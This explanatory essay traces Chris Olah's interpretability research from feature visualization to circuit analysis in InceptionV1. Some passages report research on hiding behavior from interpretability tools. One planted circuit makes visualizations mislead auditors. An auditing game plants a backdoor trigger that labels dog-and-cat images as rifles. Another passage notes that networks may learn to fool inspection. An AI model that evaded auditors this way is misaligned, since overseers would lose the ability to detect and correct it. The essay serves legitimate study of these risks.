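# Chris Olah's move from feature visualization to reverse-engineering circuits, 2017–2020

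## "Feature Visualization" (2017): pictures of what neurons respond to

Chris Olah is a machine learning researcher who studies how neural networks work internally. In 2017, at Google Brain, he and two colleagues published a method for making pictures of what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. By 2020, he was at OpenAI and wanted to use a network's weights to work out the algorithms it runs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out this goal, and the pictures had become one tool for pursuing it.

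### Layers, neurons and weights

A neural network for images is a stack of layers. Pixels enter at the bottom, each layer computes a set of numbers from the numbers in the layer before, and the last layer gives a score for every category the network can assign. The units that compute these numbers are neurons, and a neuron's output is its activation. The neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

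$$a = \max(0,\; w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_k a_k + b)$$

The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over many labeled photographs, until the network classifies most of them correctly. Because no programmer chooses the weights, it takes research to find out what any one neuron does.

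Most layers in an image network apply the same weights at every position in the image, so each set of weights produces a grid of activations, called a channel. Olah's articles mostly treat a channel as one neuron, since all its positions respond to the same pattern.

Nearly all of this work concerns one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2015) described it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. It had set the state of the art in the 2014 ImageNet contest, a yearly competition to sort photographs into categories. It has roughly 7,000 neurons, counting each channel as one neuron, in layers with names such as mixed3b, mixed4a and mixed5a. The numbers increase with distance from the input image.

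### From DeepDream to Google Brain

Olah came to the subject as a software engineering intern at Google. In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism*. They took an image of random noise and adjusted it step by step towards what the network classed as a banana, until banana shapes appeared. They also fed in ordinary photographs, picked a layer, and amplified whatever that layer already responded to. After enough passes, a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. Google released the code as DeepDream, and the results grew into what *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) called "a small art movement".

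The post also used the technique to diagnose mistakes that are hard to spot from accuracy figures. Pictures optimized for "dumbbell" included muscular arms, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without somebody lifting it.

Olah spent four years at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, before he moved to OpenAI, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. His main work from the early part of that period was *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), published in November 2017 in the online journal *Distill*. It turned the DeepDream technique into a systematic way of inspecting a network, and Ludwig Schubert made an appendix with pictures for every channel of InceptionV1. Google Research described the progression across the layers when it announced the article,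 from edges to textures, patterns, parts of objects and then objects.

### The method

Feature visualization holds the network's weights fixed and changes the image, the reverse of training. The program starts from random noise, runs it through the network and measures the activation of the chosen neuron. It then computes the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels, which is how much the activation would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the core idea in 2009.

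Write $I$ for the image and $a_n(x, y, z; I)$ for the activation in layer $n$, at position $(x, y)$, in channel $z$. For a neuron at one position, the program looks for

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; a_n(x, y, z; I)$$

and for a whole channel it looks for the image with the highest average over all $H \times W$ positions:

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{x,y} a_n(x, y, z; I)$$

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel version for most of their pictures. If $f$ stands for whichever objective the researcher has chosen, each step has the standard form, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also gives:

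$$I \leftarrow I + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(I)}{\partial I}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The procedure finds a local maximum, so a better image may exist elsewhere.

The same method works with other objectives. Maximizing the sum of a layer's squared activations gives DeepDream. To picture an output category, one can maximize either its raw score or its probability after the final normalization. The authors got better images from the raw score. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to make "banana" more likely is often to make every other category less likely, which need not produce a banana. The authors also considered that the probability might be harder to optimize.

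### Noise, and how to get rid of it

The method fails when run exactly as described. The image fills with fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the neuron strongly but mean nothing to a person. Olah and his coauthors did not fully understand why. They traced an important part of the problem to strided convolutions and pooling, which shrink the network's grids from one layer to the next. These operations create a checkerboard of strong and weak spots in the gradient, which builds up in the image over repeated steps. The patterns also seem closely related to adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

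One remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image by small random amounts before each step. Noise that depends on the exact position of every pixel then stops activating the neuron, but a curve or an eye still activates it.

The other remedy changes the search's coordinates. Neighboring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, and a search that adjusts pixels one by one ignores this. "Feature Visualization" instead represents the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine (the Fourier basis), and scales them so that all frequencies have equal energy. The search then changes the fine waves, which carry the noise, more slowly. A pixel's red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together, so the method removes that correlation too, using measurements from the training photographs.

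Specialists in optimization call such a change of coordinates preconditioning. Alexander Mordvintsev had found earlier that evening out the frequencies in the gradient had a radical effect on the pictures, and Olah recognized that this method was ordinary gradient ascent in a different basis. Preconditioning changes which maximum the search reaches and how quickly, but not the objective or its maxima. "Feature Visualization" leaves open whether it does more than save time. Plain gradient ascent kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was only slow. But preconditioning reduced the noise even when no other method of reducing it was used.

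The published recipe optimizes an image for 2,560 steps in the color-decorrelated Fourier basis, using the Adam optimizer (a variant of gradient ascent that adapts its step sizes) with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to five degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops the padding. Olah and his coauthors released the code as a library named Lucid.

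All of these choices restrict what the picture can look like, and "Feature Visualization" acknowledges the drawbacks. It arranges the known methods on a spectrum by how strong the restriction is. With no restriction, the result is adversarial noise. A strong restriction, such as a second network that has learned to generate realistic images, produces near-photographs but makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. The paper's own method is towards the weak end.

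### Why not just look at photographs?

A simpler way to learn about a neuron is to run the whole dataset through the network and look at the photographs that activate it most. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred optimization because it separates what makes a neuron respond from what usually appears alongside it. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs' faces, the neuron may be responding to the face or only to the eyes, and the photographs cannot show which because eyes and faces nearly always appear together. An image optimized from noise contains a face only if adding one raised the neuron's activation. Optimization is also more flexible because it can show how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well.

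Its weakness is that it tends to return a single extreme example, while a dataset offers many, at every level of activation. To make up for this the authors optimized several images together and added a diversity term that rewards them for differing. For each image they computed a table $G$, borrowed from work on artistic style transfer, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same places:

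$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} a_n(x,y,i)\, a_n(x,y,j)$$

Written out as one long list of numbers, the table of image $k$ becomes a vector $g_k$. The diversity term $D$ takes the cosine of the angle $\theta_{km}$ between the vectors of two different images, which is larger the more alike they are, adds these cosines over all pairs and reverses the sign. The program maximizes it along with the main objective:

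$$D = -\sum_{k \neq m} \cos\theta_{km}, \qquad \cos\theta_{km} = \frac{g_k \cdot g_m}{|g_k|\,|g_m|}$$

A varied set of pictures can overturn a first impression of what a neuron responds to. The single picture for unit 143 of layer mixed4a had two eyes under downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The varied set included pictures without eyes and one with upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon whose color and surface resembled dog fur. But the term that pushes the pictures to differ can also introduce features unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes.

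### What the pictures could not settle

The diversity term also revealed a worse problem, which was that a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. The varied pictures for unit 55 of layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. "Feature Visualization" concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Olah's group later called such neurons polysemantic, and came to suspect that the network spreads its features over shared neurons.

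Combinations of neurons might be the right unit to study if single neurons are not. Any weighted mixture of the neurons in a layer is a direction in the space of possible activations, and one can visualize it the same way as a neuron. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave black-and-white mosaics. Random directions often looked interpretable too, though less often than single neurons. Olah and his co-authors otherwise had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". They expected that feature visualization alone would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and offered it as a building block to combine with other tools, which Olah began doing the following year.

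### Do the pictures help people predict anything?

The 2017 article supported its claims with examples. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen later measured what people learn from the pictures, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed participants reference images for a neuron in InceptionV1, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it least. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the neuron more. In the first experiment, with ten participants, they chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images made by the 2017 method (chance was 50%) and 92% of the time with photographs as references. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants replicated the result and found no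 significant difference between experts and laypeople.

The pictures do carry information, but photographs found by simply searching the dataset carry more. The test may favor photographs, since its questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want to explain how a network behaves on natural images. They also made the task easy on purpose, using test photographs from the extreme ends of each neuron's range of responses.

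*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, directly tested the claim about causes, which the work above had not quite addressed. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and covered one of two spots with a square patch. Someone who knows what causes the activation should be able to tell which patch reduces it less. The study recruited 323 crowd workers and compared five kinds of reference image. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic pictures, 66 to 67% with photographs and other alternatives, and 60% with no reference images. Their performance did not show the advantage over dataset examples that the 2017 article had claimed for optimization.

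The same pattern holds outside InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) covered nine image networks and more than 130,000 human responses. Photographs helped people more than synthetic pictures in all nine, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. When the researchers made the task slightly harder for two of the networks, by drawing the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, performance with synthetic pictures fell close to chance.

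Even these scores probably overstate how well people understood the neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the 2023 task but replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People still scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, because they could rule out the wrong answer using the weakly activating images alone. This is no reason to reverse the ranking of photographs and synthetic pictures, but it makes a score of 80% weaker evidence of understanding.

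### Pictures that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that the pictures can be wrong. They added a circuit of six neurons to InceptionV1. One neuron distinguishes photographs from images being optimized, and switches the circuit's output between two sources accordingly. For example, the output neuron can respond to feathers in photographs while feature visualization produces a donut. Adding the circuit across the whole last layer scrambled all the pictures but lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using a different method, they gave all 512 neurons in a layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly the same picture without reducing accuracy. Someone who controls a network can therefore hide something from an auditor who relies on these pictures.

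Another of their experiments matters more for Olah's work because it used an unmodified InceptionV1, as he did. They compared, layer by layer, the activations produced by a category's synthetic picture with those produced by photographs of the same category. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated categories. They became more similar only in the last third. A synthetic picture of a cat apparently activates the "cat" output through different intermediate steps than a photograph of a cat does. The experiment covered only pictures for the output layer, so it remains unclear how far the result extends to neurons in lower layers, such as the curve detectors Olah's group later studied.

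Geirhos and colleagues added a mathematical argument. Feature visualization approximates the input that maximizes a function and, at best, the input that minimizes it as well. Someone who knows the function's maximum and minimum values and always guesses the midpoint is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, because for every function there is another with the same extremes on which the prediction is off by at least half the range. This is a worst-case result and does not show that trained networks contain such functions, but it does mean that any confidence in the pictures has to come from other knowledge about the network. The researchers advised using feature visualization to explore and to form hypotheses, never to confirm them, and always together with photographs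 from the dataset, as Olah had recommended.

The recipe has also aged. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, applied it to newer networks, made pictures for their output categories, and let each network classify its own pictures. ResNet-50 assigned only 21% of them to the intended category. Their replacement stops maximizing the activation and instead adjusts the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs, which raised the figure to almost 100%. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further in the same direction and replaced the single best image with a whole distribution of images. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a natural image $x$ and $s(x)$ the activation it produces, they draw samples from

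$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

At $\beta = 0$ this returns ordinary images, and a larger $\beta$ favors images that activate the feature more. Both methods make the images more realistic by moving towards the strong end of the 2017 spectrum of regularization, where the risk of reintroducing mere correlations is greatest.

### Variable names

In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), Olah compared a trained network to a compiled program whose source code is missing. He responded to doubts about the visualizations by telling a questioner that they are "just variable names". A label like 4c:447 means nothing to most people, and a picture of what the neuron responds to is a more suggestive label. The code is in the weights, which define a car detector in terms of window, wheel and car-body detectors in the previous layer. Anyone who distrusts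 the name "wheel detector" can check how the weights build that neuron from earlier ones, and so on back to the pixels. Olah still held that the pictures provide some causal evidence, but he thought real confidence requires a detailed investigation of the neuron by many methods.

This reply drops much of what the 2017 article claimed for optimization, and it fits the Tübingen results better. A poor label can mislead someone reading a program even though it doesn't affect how the program runs, because a weight between two neurons makes sense only to someone who knows what both respond to. Olah granted that tracing every name back to the pixels is a lot of work. No single name would be correct for a neuron like unit 55 of mixed4e.

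## "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" and Olah's turn to the weights, 2018–2019

By the end of 2017 Olah and his colleagues had a picture for every channel of InceptionV1, which could suggest what the channel responded to. When Olah and Satyanarayan announced "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" on Google's research blog on 6 March 2018, they acknowledged that the earlier work had not shown how neurons "connect to what the network does in practice". "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" combined feature visualization with two existing techniques, attribution and matrix factorization, to examine one decision at a time. Mordvintsev had built the first demonstrations in 2015, and Olah had added attribution in early 2017, before "Feature Visualization" came out.

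### Labels for activations

When InceptionV1 processes a photograph, each layer produces a three-dimensional block of numbers, with two dimensions for the position in the image and one for the channel. Someone who reads these numbers directly learns only that, say, neuron 538 was slightly active. Olah and Satyanarayan sorted the activations at one position by size and put each channel's feature visualization next to its activation, so that the reader sees, for example, a picture of a floppy ear instead of an index. They called this a semantic dictionary.

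"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" favors pictures over words because words lose detail. For example, the phrase "floppy ear detector" fits several detectors in InceptionV1, even though they appear to differ in the length and droopiness of the ears they respond to and in what surrounds the ear.

A single picture can also represent the activations of all the channels at one position. Together they form a direction, and the program can optimize an image for that direction as it does for a neuron. Repeating this at every position turns a layer into a grid of small pictures, and "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" scales each one by the overall strength of the activations at its position.

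### Which neurons influenced the decision

Attribution estimates how much each part of an image or network contributed to an output. Its usual form is the saliency map, a heat map over the pixels of the input. Olah and Satyanarayan objected that one pixel means little by itself, and that such a map covers only one category at a time. They applied attribution to the hidden layers instead. If $s$ is the network's score for a category, the attribution of the activation at position $(x, y)$ in channel $z$ is

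$$A(x,y,z) = a(x,y,z)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a(x,y,z)}$$

This is the activation multiplied by the rate at which the score rises with it. Adding $A$ over all positions in the floppy-ear detector's channel estimates how much that detector contributed, and adding it over all channels at one position estimates how much that position contributed. The same formula works between hidden layers, with a neuron in a higher layer in place of $s$. Readers of the interactive article could click on a channel to see which lower channels had contributed to it and which higher ones it supported.

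The main example is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, which the network might label "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". The program runs the photograph through the network and records the activations in layer mixed4d. It computes each channel's attribution to both labels and takes the difference as the channel's net evidence for one over the other. It then shows the channels with the most evidence, each as its picture. A floppy-ear detector appears on the Labrador's side, and pointing at it brings up a heat map of where in the photograph it was active. Detecting floppy ears raised the network's score for "Labrador retriever" and, as Olah and Satyanarayan noted in the announcement, for "beagle" too.

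### Fewer, larger groups

A layer has hundreds of channels, and tens of thousands of neurons if each position counts separately, which is far more than anyone wants to look through for one photograph. Many of them are active together, so the authors grouped them. They flattened the block of activations into a table $A$ with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated it by the product of two smaller tables:

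$$\min_{P \ge 0,\; Q \ge 0} \; \lVert A - PQ \rVert^2$$

With $k$ groups, $P$ has $k$ columns and $Q$ has $k$ rows. Each column of $P$ maps where in the photograph a group is active. The matching row of $Q$ gives the group's mixture of channels. This mixture is a direction, so feature visualization can make a picture of it. Banning negative numbers makes the approximation less efficient, but Olah and Satyanarayan found that the resulting groups seemed more independent and more meaningful.

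Any such grouping discards information, so the researcher has to choose what to keep. Groups fitted to the activations describe what the network detected, while groups fitted to the attributions describe what caused the decision. Each photograph also needs its own groups. The authors devised a way to align the groups in one layer with those in later layers, though they were not sure it was the best one.

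### What attribution leaves open

These tools show which detectors influenced a particular decision, but not how the weights compute it. A high score for the floppy-ear detector does not explain how the network recognizes a floppy ear. The same detector may also have a different effect in another photograph, where the gradient is different.

One section of the article discusses its reliability. The labels are useful only if a neuron means roughly the same thing in every image and its picture shows that meaning, and the authors already knew of "poly-semantic" neurons for which this fails. They also thought that no existing attribution method was quite right. One difficulty is that neurons interact. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0, a_1 + a_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 when both inputs equal 1. If the inputs rise from zero one after the other, the first increase leaves the output at zero and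 the second gets all the credit, whichever input rises first. The formula above gives each input a credit of 1, for a total of twice the output. Olah and Satyanarayan believed that such effects did not dominate their results, because in their experience attribution to high-level features had looked more consistent than attribution to pixels, but they reported no measurement of this.

They were more confident about attribution between neighboring layers, where the relationship is essentially linear. Before negative values become zero, a neuron's total is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the attribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer is $w_{ij}\,a_i$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. The activation $a_i$ changes with every photograph, but the weight $w_{ij}$ stays the same. Dropping the activation leaves only the weight, which describes the network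 itself rather than one of its decisions. Olah turned to the weights next, though this reasoning may not be what led him there.

### When the turn happened

According to the list of contributions in *Zoom In*, which gives only the year, Olah made the first attempts to explain neurons through their weights in 2018 and built several of the tools for doing so. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) says that he drew early versions of many of its weight diagrams while investigating families of neurons in the first layers, and that he had the earliest understanding of how the network builds curve detectors out of lines and edges. *Zoom In* credits the next steps to Gabriel Goh, who found the first recurring pattern, in which negative weights make a neuron more specialized, and to Nick Cammarata, who traced much larger and deeper circuits. Olah presented the ideas in a 2019 keynote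 at VISxAI, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI, before *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020.

Olah moved from Google Brain to OpenAI during the same period. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, by Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, still listed him at Google Brain when it was published on 25 July 2018. By March 2019 he was at OpenAI. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* came out on 6 March, and he and Schubert thanked their "co-authors at Google" in OpenAI's announcement of it, *Introducing Activation Atlases*.

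It is unclear whether he began working on weights before he moved to OpenAI. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled forming a "much stronger vision" of interpretability research while at Google. He and his managers agreed that Google was probably not the best place to pursue it, so he founded the Clarity team at OpenAI. His plan for a research group therefore came before the move, but he did not say whether it already centered on weights.

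The work Olah published in early 2019 still belonged to the older line of research. An activation atlas averages groups of similar activations and makes a picture of each average, which is feature visualization applied to directions in activation space. But Olah and Schubert wrote that the results had made them more optimistic about understanding vision models "in a strong sense".

### Two views of single neurons

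Over these years Olah became more confident that single neurons were meaningful. In 2017 *Feature Visualization* questioned whether neurons were the right units, and "whether there even exist particularly meaningful directions". By March 2018 he and Satyanarayan were using InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", and were trying to find out why. Two years later Olah and colleagues reported that thousands of hours of study had convinced them that neurons, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable. Some neurons that had puzzled them at first turned out to have simple explanations.

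This confidence went beyond what the team had worked through. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a computer vision conference, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood "quite well" about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons he counted in InceptionV1. Coverage of the early layers was about 80%. "Typically understandable" was therefore a fair description of the early layers but a prediction about the rest. The team also judged for itself what counted as understanding.

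Unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to both cats and cars, was the standard counterexample in both 2017 and 2020. Olah's group still allowed for features that were directions rather than single neurons, and it kept using feature visualization to investigate and label neurons.

### Olah's reasons

Olah seems never to have explained directly in writing why he turned from visualizing features to studying weights. His reasons have to be pieced together from scattered remarks, some made years later.

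The clearest reason from the time for Olah's turn to the weights is that he and his colleagues had expected a mess and instead found orderly structure, often with symmetries. The 2020 slides suggest why few people had looked before. Researchers often inspect the weights of a network's first layer, because they know its inputs are red, green and blue. Deeper in the network, a weight connects two neurons whose meaning nobody knows. Olah compared this to a program with all its variable definitions missing. Feature visualization helped make the turn to the weights possible by supplying provisional meanings for the neurons at both ends of a weight.

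Researchers could also be more certain of claims about small circuits. They did not agree on how to evaluate interpretability work, and *Zoom In* argued that the usual proposals, benchmarks and user studies, mostly test whether a method is useful. A claim about a circuit can be shown to be false, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they change one of its weights. If the circuit is very small, the claim can be checked mathematically. But such claims cover only a tiny part of what a network does. Olah and his co-authors hoped that researchers could eventually break claims about the whole network down into claims about circuits, but they had not yet done this.

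Olah described a more personal motive in a November 2019 comment on an online forum. He wrote that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He had been obsessed for almost seven years with what goes on inside neural networks, and he found the partial answers beautiful.

In the same comment he said he had spent about three years on approaches that failed, such as visualizing very small networks and dimensionality reduction, which compresses a layer's activations into few enough numbers to plot. DeepDream excited him, but he needed roughly two more years to understand what it meant and how to use it as a scientific tool. In 2021 he told 80,000 Hours about another failed approach, a topological one that studied how networks bend their data and worked only for trivial systems. He had settled instead on an "almost stupidly simple approach" of finding out what each neuron does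 and how the neurons connect.

Most of these failures seem to date from before "Feature Visualization". They do more to explain why he began studying neurons than why he moved on to the weights in 2018. He also gave the 2021 version knowing which approach had worked, and it treats the study of neurons and the study of weights as one idea.

### The safety case of 2019

Safety was a reason too. On 1 November 2019, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, posted under the username evhub. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah called it "a pretty accurate description of my present views" and gave much of the credit to colleagues.

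Olah considered auditing the most important use of interpretability. Developers could inspect a system before releasing it, and if it had learned something dangerous, they could discard it and try again. His team practiced with a game in which one researcher altered a network and another had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The change might, for example, make the network classify any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Hubinger added that auditing works best when the system is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

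He also hoped for what he called deliberate design, in which researchers improve networks by understanding them instead of trying many changes and keeping those that raise a benchmark score. He thought that if understanding networks became normal, its absence would start to alarm people, as it would alarm an engineer asked to approve a bridge that nobody had analyzed. His own example shows how far off deliberate design was. His team had noticed that InceptionV1's neurons for three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, and concluded that adding neurons there might help. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

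"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" proposed a third use, feedback on process. People would judge how a network reached its answer as well as the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and Satyanarayan recognized in 2018 that a network trained to look right in an interpretability tool may learn to produce misleading results in that tool.

The most ambitious idea was "microscope AI", a term Cammarata coined. Developers would train a network to predict data but never let it act in the world, and people would study what it had learned. With Google Translate, for example, they would extract what the program had learned about languages instead of using its translations. Olah thought a microscope was unlikely to compete with AI systems that act, and relied mainly on the other uses. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post after the first circuits articles had appeared,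 proposed the board game Go as a test. Players had learned a great deal from the moves of superhuman Go programs, but Filan knew of nothing new about the game that anyone had learned by looking inside them.

All of this depends on how thoroughly people can understand a network. Olah imagined a kind of reverse compilation that would turn a network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network, and people could produce it if they were willing to inspect every neuron. When the commenter Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant, Goh replied that the readable version should be able to replace the original without any loss of accuracy. It could round weights and omit those that made no difference to accuracy, but the team was not interested in interpretable approximations. However, two networks can be equally accurate and make different mistakes,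 so this standard could miss differences that matter to an auditor looking for rare, dangerous behavior.

Hubinger also raised the worry that better understanding would speed up AI development overall. Olah agreed that it probably would, but he was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm, partly because any speed-up would come from researchers understanding their systems, which would also make those systems easier to align.

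### A predicted curve

Olah drew a curve showing how he expected interpretability to change as models became more powerful. The curve starts high, with simple methods such as linear regression, whose coefficients are easy to read. It falls for weak neural networks, which in his view lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. It then rises as networks get better. His evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He expected the rise to continue until roughly human-level performance. Beyond that, he thought, interpretability would fall again because the concepts, though still crisp, would become alien to people. Hubinger suggested that this final drop might not occur if AI helped people interpret the networks.

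The rising part matters most for safety, because it predicts that interpretability will improve as AI approaches human ability. Filan thought the evidence for it was weak. Even if a network's concepts are simple, they may be hard to recover. Similarly, neuroscientists struggle to find people's everyday concepts in the wiring of the brain, even though other people understand those concepts easily.

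If the rising part of the curve is right, newer and stronger image networks should be easier to interpret than InceptionV1, but none of them was in Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's 2023 study. A defender of the curve could reply that image classifiers had overtaken people on ImageNet by then, so InceptionV1 might sit near the peak and its successors on the way down. But the curve has no units, so it can fit almost any result. The study is also limited because it tested how well people could predict a neuron's response from example images, which is different from reading a circuit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues' 2026 work suggests that scores on this task overstate how well people understand the neurons, so a gap of a few points between two networks may mean little.

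Language models fit the prediction no better. In his 2023 talk, Olah reported that transformers, the networks behind language models, have much more superposition than vision models, meaning that more of their features share neurons. He had also come to see superposition as the main obstacle to the whole approach. This is weak evidence about the curve itself, because transformers differ from InceptionV1 in architecture and training as well as capability. But it does mean that individual neurons were harder to interpret in the more capable systems.

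## The Circuits thread: reading algorithms from the weights of one network

Olah's team reported its work on weights in the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that *Distill* published from March 2020. *Distill* described the plan as going through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and trying to understand each one and its connections. The network seemed small enough for a group to attempt this. Each article would cover one circuit or one small family of features, a much narrower topic than most machine learning papers take on. The journal invited experts in neighboring fields to publish criticism alongside the articles and asked readers to treat the whole thread as early, exploratory research.

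Olah and colleagues opened the thread with *Zoom In*, which made three claims. The first was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that each corresponds to a direction in a layer, often a single neuron. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They added that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits.

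They called the claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and his coauthors saw value in stating a strong version of an idea even if part of it might be wrong. They thought circuits research could continue if universality proved false, though researchers might then have to concentrate on a handful of important networks.

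### How to read a weight

In an image network, a neuron takes in each earlier channel at several neighboring positions and has a separate weight for each position. The connection between two channels is therefore a small grid of weights. If $W_{c \to d}(i,j)$ is the weight from channel $c$ to channel $d$ at an offset of $i$ columns and $j$ rows, and $b_d$ is a constant, the activation of $d$ at position $(x,y)$ is

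$$a_d(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b_d + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} W_{c \to d}(i,j)\; a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative totals with zero. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues explained in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) that the weight between two neurons depends only on their relative position. Someone who knows what both channels respond to can see from the grid of weights where the earlier feature has to appear.

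A toy car detector with invented numbers shows how this works. It has two inputs, a window detector and a wheel detector, with a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each and a constant of −3:

$$W_{\text{window}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{wheel}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that in a photograph of a car, the window detector has an activation of 1 at two positions in the top row, and the wheel detector has an activation of 1 in the two bottom corners. The total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the car detector is active. If the car is upside down, the windows are in the bottom row and the wheels are in the top corners, so the total is −2 − 2 − 3 = −7, which ReLU turns into 0. The results differ only because the same parts are arranged differently, and a reader can predict this from the grids without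 running the network.

InceptionV1 is messier because many of its neurons receive their inputs through an intermediate step that compresses the earlier layer into a few channels. The team multiplied the weights of the two steps together and read the product as a single grid. This ignores a ReLU between the steps, so the grids in the articles are slightly simplified.

### Ten neurons for curves

The thread's most thorough investigation concerned ten neurons in layer mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Researchers broadly agreed that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain neurons for things like ears or faces. Curve detectors fall between edge detectors and these more complex neurons. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels.

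*Zoom In* offered seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Four concern how the neurons behave, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reported them in detail. Feature visualization always produced curves, even with the diversity term from 2017. The photographs that activated the neurons most also contained curves at the expected orientation. For one neuron, 3b:379, many of these photographs showed clocks, so the researchers used attribution to check that the curved rim was responsible.

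Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly they activated 3b:379. The images that activated it strongly reliably showed curves. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They thought the remainder came from labeling errors and from noisy images that wrongly activated the neuron. Attribution did reveal faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labeled as having none, but the attribution pictures come from feature visualization, so they are a less independent check than the labels.

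Drawn curves gave a cleaner test, and some raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. Changes in color or brightness made little difference, but barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations. In the last of the four behavioral tests, the researchers slowly rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons. As its activation fell, the neuron for the next orientation became active.

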